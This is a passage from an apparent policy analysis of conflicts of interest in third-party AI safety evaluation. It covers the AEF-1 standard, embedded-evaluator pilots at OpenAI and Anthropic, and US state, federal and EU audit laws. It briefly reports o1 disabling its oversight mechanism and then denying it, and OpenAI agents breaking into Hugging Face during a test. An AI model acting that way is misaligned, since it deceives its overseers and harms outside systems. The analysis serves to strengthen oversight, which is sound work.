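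AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise them, the evaluator needs enough access to the model, at least the freedom to put open-ended queries to it, along with enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. Three of its clauses deal with conflicts of interest:

- Section 2.2 states that the developer did not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator.
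- Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. Transluce wrote its own policy to meet this clause.
- Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts clearly. A checklist asks, among other things, whether a competitor holds shares in the evaluator and whether any of the staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor.

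Section 2.2 prohibits an arrangement, while section 2.4 relies on disclosure and leaves readers to decide how much a conflict matters. Disclosure would have helped readers of OpenAI's FrontierMath result in December 2024, but it is less effective against the unnoticed bias that Moore and colleagues measured. The evaluator also fills in the checklist about itself.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18, sets stricter terms for evaluators who work inside developers. Under the letter, frontier companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them, and the evaluators should accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. Read strictly, the bar on other business would exclude Accenture as an evaluator at Anthropic. The letter also calls for mechanisms that assure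 evaluators of continued funding after an unflattering report, and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits. More than 100 people initially signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluators.

The ban on pay that depends on findings would end the crudest feature of the ratings market, in which an issuer paid for a rating only if it chose to publish it. It would not stop a developer that dislikes a report from hiring a different evaluator next time, so the letter's request for secure funding matters more. Read literally, the ban could also cover a good scheme like the one in Gujarat, where auditors earned more when their readings were closer to the back-checks.

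### Bak-Coleman's objections and the evaluators' answers

In November 2026 the scientist Joe Bak-Coleman argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the forum's members were too close to the AI industry to call themselves independent. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a foundation called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors. He applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment.

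Bak-Coleman published a network diagram of these ties, which he built with extensive help from AI, and he invites corrections. Such a diagram shows that connections exist, but it barely distinguishes a job someone left years ago from a current source of money, and a field with few specialists would look closely connected however it was funded. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Elizabeth Barnes of METR writes that developers' safety arguments depend more and more on the details of how they train their models, so METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for the developers, and compete with them on pay. Rating agencies similarly gained inside knowledge when they accepted issuers' fees along with access to private records, but METR gains it by hiring, without taking developers' fees.

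After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1. He replied on December 3 with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critique of the standard. He notes that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and that nearly all its references are about AI, although researchers in medicine and other fields have written about conflicts of interest for decades.

His most convincing objection is that the checklist's employment question covers only people who "simultaneously work" for a developer, so it misses those who have just left, have recently consulted or are waiting for a job offer. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. American law is also stricter for rating agencies. When an analyst leaves for a company that the agency rates, the agency must review any of that company's ratings the analyst worked on during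 the year before.

Bak-Coleman gives an example of each gap. A co-author of a Transluce report on how models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, respond to mental health problems had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to GPT-4o's system card. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's May 2026 report on risks at frontier companies, including OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. Someone who was discussing a job with Anthropic worked on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

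The job talks are the most serious of the three, because a future employer can still reward a favorable report, while a former one has little left to offer except shares that the person has kept. Bak-Coleman's source for them is the disclosures section of METR's assessment, so METR told readers more than the checklist required. It is still unclear whether the person should have worked on the assessment at all. Transluce's policy requires recusal for anyone who works for a developer or has a significant financial interest in it. Extending that to anyone negotiating for a job would be a small burden on evaluators, since it would affect only a few people at a time. A four-year exclusion for everyone who has worked at a developer would be a much larger burden, because it would remove many of the people who know how these companies train their models. Disclosure is probably enough for former employees,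 with recusal if they still hold shares.

He also objects that section 2.2 covers only control by the developer being evaluated, so it would not stop OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that assessed Anthropic, or the reverse. He gives Goodfire as an example, though he acknowledges that the public announcements do not show Anthropic has any control over it. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. When American heart associations write medical guidelines, they treat a competitor's money as a conflict, and members with such ties may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator could similarly let people with ties to a competitor supply technical knowledge while others write the conclusions.

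He objects that AEF-1 lets people who fund evaluators hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This could matter for Epoch AI, whose accounts list about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) between June 2022 and October 2026, or 96 percent of its donations with a listed amount. The foundation's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook founder and early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, gave Epoch AI $600,000 directly and is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported both Epoch AI and METR.

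Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Those donors no longer profit personally, but if the vehicle's gains later pay for grants, evaluators can still hope for more money when Anthropic does well. There is no evidence that these donors have tried to influence a verdict, and a foundation has less reason to try than a company selling the product. However, Kedia and colleagues found that Moody's favored companies in which its two largest shareholders had invested, so indirect ties can matter too. Requiring evaluators to publish their main donors' holdings in frontier developers would be a small burden and would let readers judge for themselves.

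Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the influence that the prospect of future access has on evaluators. He invents an evaluator called Andy, who worries that he will lose a job offer and his next invitation if his report is less than glowing, and who writes a favorable one. Better disclosure could reveal the job offer. The invitation is harder to deal with, because a developer can decide whether to let the evaluator back in after the report is published, without giving a reason.

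## Control of access and publication in AI evaluation

The developer decides which evaluators get access, what they see, how long they stay, what they may publish and whether they return. Even an evaluator that charges nothing can therefore lose the access it needs to do its work.

Access benefits an evaluator much as a fee does. An evaluator that has worked inside a developer can publish research that nobody else can produce, which helps it attract donors and staff. Granting access costs the developer little money, and unless the contract promises a second visit, the developer can decline to offer one.

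### How honest evaluators reach milder verdicts

Suppose four honest evaluators would call the same ambiguous evidence a serious problem 10, 30, 50 and 70 percent of the time. A developer that picks one at random has a 40 percent chance of a bad verdict. If it instead picks at random between the two it finds easiest to work with, and those are also the two most lenient, the chance falls to 20 percent. This is rating shopping done before the test, though the developer may sincerely believe that it chose the most constructive team.

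Limits on what evaluators see have a similar effect. Suppose a developer has ten internal test reports, two of them worrying, and lets the evaluator read four. If the developer picks the four at random, the evaluator will miss both worrying reports one time in three. In practice the chance is probably higher, because an engineer is more likely to hand over finished, well-documented tests than odd results that nobody has explained. An evaluator that misses both can truthfully write that the tests it examined raised no serious concern.

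Testing time matters most when the behaviour is rare. If a model sabotages its task once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator that studies 3,000 runs has a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. With 500 runs the chance is 39 percent. Short tests also underestimate what a model can do, an error that nearly always favours the developer. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in 2025 and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

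Restrictions on publishing can change an evaluation's conclusion as well as the evidence it presents. An evaluator whose best evidence is confidential must choose between an alarming conclusion that readers cannot check and a milder one that the public evidence supports. Good researchers try not to claim more than they can show, so they lean toward the milder one.

An evaluator's wish to be given access again is harder to guard against, because it can have a public-spirited motive. Suppose a finding could fairly be called either "a serious weakness" or "an area for improvement", and the evaluator expects to find worse problems next year. The harsher wording slightly raises the risk of losing that later access, so the evaluator can choose the milder wording for the sake of safety. The S&P managers who discussed market share were weighing money against accuracy and could at least see the conflict,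 but an evaluator weighing one safety benefit against another may not think it has one.

If each of the five powers independently stopped only a fifth of serious findings, together they would keep about two-thirds from reaching the public.

### The pledges of September 2026

Outside evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Models may also recognise a test, which makes their good behaviour during it less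 informative.

Apollo's remedy was embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access to its internal models and records. They could study checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI said that comparing checkpoints would show when a worrying behaviour began, according to *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch interviews. The evaluators interviewed welcomed the idea but wanted to know whether they would be watchdogs or vendors.

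In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on September 12 and spoke of "employee-like access". Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

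The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on September 18, while the details were still undecided. Besides the financial conditions described earlier, the signatories asked for the access that a developer gives its own highly privileged employees and for private conversations with staff. They accepted redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. They also wanted each company to have several evaluators, who would be free to say where they disagreed with one another.

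On the same day, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, while Epoch AI's largest donor has given it about $48 million in four years. If the companies invest that much, a firm that Anthropic chose could become one of the largest employers of AI evaluators, and the rest of the industry could adopt its methods.

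Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic pays Accenture, while also saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

OpenAI set out its own principles on September 22. It wants assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. It also wants them to check whether staff followed the conditions in those arguments and whether its training rewards deception. Assessors would give the developer time to fix problems before publication, and the developer could request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

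It is reasonable to give a developer time to fix a dangerous flaw before publication, because publishing it immediately could help attackers. But the delay means that the public may first read about the flaw as a problem the developer has already solved. In a safety case, the developer writes the claims, so an assessor who checks each one carefully could still overlook a risk that the developer never mentioned.

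### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

By October the companies were negotiating how much of this independence evaluators would have. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the parties had discussed having the developers' employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

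The two sources said both developers wanted strict control over publication until at least October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Stan (2026) reports the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

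The report rests on unnamed sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of it. Weeks earlier, Amodei had seemed to rule out a right to approve a newcomer's report. Such a right also affects the evaluators least able to resist it, since a new firm lacks the reputation that would make its public resignation damaging to Anthropic.

The companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. In its October update on evaluators, Anthropic explained that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that details about its training methods or computing power are commercially sensitive. Publishing a method that speeds up AI research would also help less careful developers, which safety researchers have as much reason to avoid as shareholders do. But the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, as a person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters.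 For example, how fast a developer's AI is improving its successor matters for safety, but it is also the developer's most valuable secret.

A ban on evaluators working at two developers at once would protect those secrets, but it would force METR to choose between Anthropic, where it now has employee-like access, and OpenAI, where it is taking part in a pilot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* compared several developers using private information from each, which an exclusive evaluator could not do. An evaluator tied to one developer would also have no other developer to work with if the two fell out.

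### The terms of OpenAI's pilot

On November 16 OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | A condition of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six staff for four months |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
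| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | It sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks, starting in early December |

Transluce published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI approves each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can see the models' raw reasoning, which is the text a model writes before it answers, and a selection of internal tests. It can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and a safety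 committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly if this process is not enough.

Transluce controls what its report says, with two exceptions. OpenAI sees the report before publication and may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". This wording covers much more than the forum's list, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders most need embedded evaluators for those models, since the public can test released models itself. The safety committee, which Transluce describes as independent, will receive the complete findings, while the public will see only the redacted version.

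Apollo Research can publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" and treats as essential. Transluce obtained a similar right and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

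The economics of rating shopping explains why these rights are valuable but limited. Investors can assume the worst about a rating they know an issuer has hidden, and a reader who learns that OpenAI refused to show Transluce a particular test can do the same. Redactions are harder to interpret, because the reader cannot tell whether they hide a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

The terms for employee interviews are stricter. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it, a step called attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

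If an engineer mentioned that a team had skipped a safety check before using a new model internally, Apollo could look for a record of the check. If it found none, it could ask OpenAI to confirm the story, but that might reveal who had talked. The rule protects OpenAI against one employee's mistake or grudge, but it also gives engineers good reason to keep quiet about problems. This concern is greater because OpenAI had recently fired staff. Koch (2026), who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings showed the risks of self-policing.

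According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period can protect trade secrets by keeping evaluators away from rival developers for some months, but this leaves them more dependent on their current host. It can instead protect the public by delaying evaluators from taking jobs at the company they assessed, which would close part of the gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. Anyone judging the pilot should ask which kind the assessors accepted.

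Conflicts are most obvious at Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. That seems right, since the main readers of its findings are OpenAI's researchers. The work may be useful, but it resembles consulting more than auditing. Apollo has a milder conflict, since it has collaborated with OpenAI on several studies, and long relationships were associated with better ratings in Mählmann's data on rating agencies.

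The planned follow-up may put the most pressure on Transluce's verdict. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not finalised the details. The six-week pilot ends around the middle of January, so OpenAI will probably be reading a draft of Transluce's report while the two organisations negotiate Transluce's access for the next assessment.

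### Objections to the pilot

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He also notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

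The objection about Slack is especially strong given the credit rating cases, in which investigators relied mainly on messages between colleagues to learn why S&P delayed its models. Messages between engineers may reveal worries that are missing from documents prepared for an evaluator, which show what the company is willing to defend.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work, said the assessors get "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. No law required any of this, and Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of assessors. A cautious start is defensible for a company that had lost control of its own agents four months earlier. But the terms of a pilot tend to become the starting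 point for the next negotiation, so evaluators will find it hard to win terms later that they didn't get at the start.

### Unfavourable findings that reached the public

Evaluators that depend on developers for access have still published unfavourable findings. One appeared in OpenAI's own system card for o1. In a test by Apollo Research, o1 disabled its oversight mechanism and then denied having done so. Apollo had no access to the model's raw reasoning and had to ask o1 to summarise it, and OpenAI warned that these summaries might not be faithful. Apollo could still detect the behaviour, but the restriction made it harder to tell why the model had behaved that way.

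METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covered a more damaging episode, the attack on Hugging Face. According to NPR, the attack alarmed the AI field when the details came out. Three months after the report, OpenAI included METR in its pilot.

This is evidence that developers do not always punish bad news by withdrawing access. It is weaker than it looks because Hugging Face was the victim and the attack became public, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet. Excluding METR soon afterwards would also have drawn attention. The case does not show what a developer would do about a finding that only it and the evaluator know about.

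METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to answering that question. In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just below two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

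The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers the wrong impression, and only someone with the private report could have shown this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the review, but did not remove this conclusion.

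Anthropic made heavy use of its right to redact in the companion assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the information they covered. It also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that another expert might have read differently.

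Anthropic gave METR broad access and then removed much of the evidence from its report, while OpenAI limited what its assessors could see. Anthropic's approach seems better for the public, provided the evaluator can state its conclusions freely and disclose the redactions. An evaluator has to see a problem to warn about it, but it can give the warning without describing what it saw.

None of these reports documents an evaluator changing a verdict to please a developer. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a softened verdict would look like any other mild one, and an unpublished finding would leave no public trace. The unfavourable reports are also a selected sample, since they include only those that were published. Even if outsiders could confirm that all five of these reports, on o1, o3, the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's research, were published unchanged, developers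 could still be softening many others. If they softened 45 percent of all reports, five randomly chosen reports would all be unchanged about one time in twenty.

Developers see some reports before publication, so evidence of whether they influence the conclusions may already exist in the differences between the drafts and the final texts. Comparable evidence about the rating agencies came out only when investigators demanded their files. Evaluators could make this evidence available sooner by depositing a dated copy of each draft with someone outside the developer, who could protect confidential details and report whether the conclusions had changed.

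## Who chooses and pays the auditor under AI laws and bills

No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to admit embedded evaluators, so the companies could set most of the terms themselves. Three American states passed laws on outside audits in 2026, a federal bill is before Congress, and the European Union has had a code of practice since 2025. Several of these texts rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or systems. All the texts let the developer choose its auditor, though some limit the choice to approved firms.

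| Text | Is an audit compulsory? | Who selects the auditor? | Who pays? | Which conflicts does it bar? | Who checks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 for large developers | Developer | Developer | A financial interest of either party in the other; pay that depends on the result | No licensing body |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | Developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Not specified | Each IVO proposes its own conflict policy | Consumer protection department |
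| California SB 813 | No | Developer | Developer, at market rates | Pay that depends on the result; operational or management dependence | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | No | Developer | Developer, at reasonable rates | Interests that impair independence; auditing one's own work; job talks during the audit | Government Operations Agency |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Yes, twice a year for the largest developers | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Depends on the licence criteria | Commerce Department |
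| EU Code of Practice | For signatories, with exceptions | Developer | Not specified | Evaluators must be independent | No licensing body |

### A compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require an audit. The governor signed its law on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The details here come from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is an earlier official text than the signed act. The bill applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, earn over $500 million a year.

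Under the bill, a developer may pay its auditor but may not make the payment depend on the findings. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. This rule would stop Anthropic, which invested in Goodfire, from hiring it as an auditor, but would not stop OpenAI. Whether Anthropic could hire Accenture depends on whether their joint business counts as a "financial interest", which the bill does not define.

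A fixed fee does not remove the pressure on an auditor to report favourably, because the developer decides each year whether to hire it again. If the fee is $2 million and the auditor has a 90 percent chance of keeping the client each year, it can expect nine more audits. If an unfavourable report lowers that chance to 50 percent for the next year only, the auditor can expect five. An honest unfavourable report would therefore cost the auditor $8 million in expected fees, even though the fee for each audit does not depend on the result.

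The auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. The law lists what the framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the developer sets the thresholds. An auditor can therefore truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework. An advantage of this narrow task is that two auditors should usually agree on whether a company ran a test it had promised to run, and fees seem to have influenced credit ratings least where there was little room for judgment.

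The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and forbid it to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and material that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. This list is narrower than the one in OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, which also covers "other non-public information". The state's emergency agency and the Attorney General, who enforces the law, also receive the redacted copy.

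Under the bill, a developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, the first penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The bill sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

### Voluntary verification in Connecticut and California

Accounts of Connecticut's programme cite two bill numbers because legislators passed it twice. They first put it in section 33 of SB 5, then repealed that section and replaced it with a similar one in HB 5222, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the later bill (2026). The surviving text, section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), takes effect on October 1, 2027, and the pilot ends on March 31, 2031.

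The state may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under the act, each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, measures and targets, and the state decides whether to approve it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) instead describes IVOs as applying state-set standards. Because standards can differ between IVOs, the act invites a form of rating shopping. If a model had a 40 percent chance of satisfying each of five IVOs, and their judgments were independent, the chance that at least one would verify it would be 92 percent.

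California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* had reported in August that the bill had failed. The essay also described an early version that would have protected certified developers in lawsuits. Legislators had dropped that protection, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

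The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each year, an IVO must report any changes in its funding. The law does not require developers to hire an IVO.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029 nobody may sell an audit of compliance with California law without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A firm may not assign someone to audit a company where that person worked on the same subject in the previous 12 months. Auditors may not discuss jobs with the company during the audit, but they may start talks the day after they finish. An earlier version would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

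AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company but does not require the company to publish it. A developer could commission three audits and show customers only the most favorable one.

None of the three states provides public money for auditors. Connecticut will run its pilot "within available appropriations" and sets nothing aside for the IVOs. California will charge auditors registration fees to cover the cost of the register. Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering its law. This gives the state a way to collect a levy, but the money pays for the state's own work, and developers still pay their auditors directly.

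### The federal bills and the European code

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, it built on Illinois's audit requirement but called for audits twice a year. Developers would have to "retain a licensed IVO" (independent verification organization), according to the sponsors' summary quoted in Cybersecurity Dive. The IVO would report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

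The draft would also have protected IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. That would have removed one of the few penalties for careless work, but it might have been necessary to attract any IVOs, since the rating agencies withheld their consent when the Dodd-Frank Act made them liable as experts.

The two sponsors introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to Policy Gradients, which supports the bill, a licensed IVO would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework is adequate, and a separate third-party auditor would certify that each large developer follows its own framework. Illinois requires only the compliance check. A judgment about adequacy would tell the public more, but it leaves more room for a lenient opinion, so it matters more who chooses the IVO. AI Frontiers objects that under the American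 plans, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them.

Congress had not passed either text by December 4, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The July version would have barred states from passing new laws on third-party audits, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. Trahan's later revision would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Illinois could accept a federal audit in place of its own if the federal requirements were at least substantially equivalent.

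The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models could pose large-scale risks agree to have qualified independent outsiders test those models, as well as testing them themselves. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look early for a suitable evaluator and cannot find one. The code suggests searching through a public call lasting 20 business days. Because the developer judges who is suitable, the second exception could excuse a half-hearted search. A developer that uses this exception must still allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

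### What a certificate is worth in court

Legal protection can make an AI certificate worth buying whatever its quality, much as the regulatory licence Partnoy describes does for a credit rating. Under the early version of SB 813, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

Suppose a developer faces lawsuits worth $200 million and has a 40 percent chance of losing them. If the presumption cuts that chance to 25 percent, the certificate saves the developer $30 million on average, whether the certifier spent an afternoon or six months on the model. The developer's best choice is then the quickest and cheapest certifier that the state accepts.

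The laws that passed offer a weaker benefit. In Connecticut, a company can present its verification as evidence when a private person sues over an injury or property damage that the verification covered. It cannot do so when the Attorney General or a state agency brings the case, or if the company acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. In California, the fact that someone performed an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

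The quality of an audit matters again when a jury can weigh it. If a careful audit cut the chance of losing to 25 percent and a careless one only to 38 percent, the careful one would be worth $30 million and the careless one $4 million. For the jury to tell them apart, the injured person's lawyers have to find out how the auditor worked. California makes this easier by requiring registered auditors to keep the evidence for their results for at least ten years.

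Passing an audit gives developers no protection in court in Illinois. They still have reason to prefer a lenient auditor, because a report that they broke their own framework could help the Attorney General sue them.

### The case for licensed, competing verifiers

Supporters of independent verification organizations (IVOs) argue that officials understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. AI Frontiers traces the idea of IVOs to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who proposed that governments set safety goals and license private regulators to compete at meeting them. Dean Ball, a policy writer, developed a similar plan, which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Fathom (2026) praised the FRONTIER Act for creating a "competitive marketplace" of verifiers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington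 Examiner article by a Fathom author, argues that the public now depends almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose, which even an imperfect verifier could improve on.

The licence is also supposed to keep competing verifiers honest, because an IVO that loses it loses every client, whereas a strict verdict may drive away only one. Suppose an IVO has four clients, each worth $5 million a year, and one will leave unless it gets a favourable verdict. Leniency protects $5 million a year and puts $20 million at risk, so the IVO does better financially by being honest if leniency carries more than a 25 percent chance of losing the licence. With 20 such clients, the chance would only have to exceed 5 percent. Few companies train frontier models, so most IVOs will probably have only a few large clients, and the government would have to catch a large share of lenient verdicts to deter them.

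Connecticut can revoke an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the verification was meant to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. That could work for common, visible harms, which would expose bad verdicts much as defaults expose bad ratings. Revocation would come too late to prevent a catastrophe. California can act earlier, for example over conflicts of interest or poor records, but no state law requires anyone to repeat a sample of an IVO's tests, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

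Revoking a licence could also be hard in practice. If the government had licensed only three IVOs and closed one, the other two would each have 50% more work, with audits due every six months. Suspending an IVO from one type of assessment would be a more credible threat, as when the SEC barred S&P from rating some commercial mortgage bonds for a year. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* raises a further doubt, because an office with few staff would struggle to supervise the firms it had licensed.

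Competition among raters paid by issuers has tended to raise ratings, as when Fitch gained market share and when new agencies entered after the crisis. Licensing can counter this pressure by setting a minimum standard where officials can measure that standard, but much less so in Connecticut, where the IVOs propose their own. Standards will also become outdated. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Ohio's pending HB 628 would let the state revoke a licence when an IVO's methods become obsolete, but officials would need to be able to recognise obsolete methods.

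## Proposals to separate AI evaluators from developers' money

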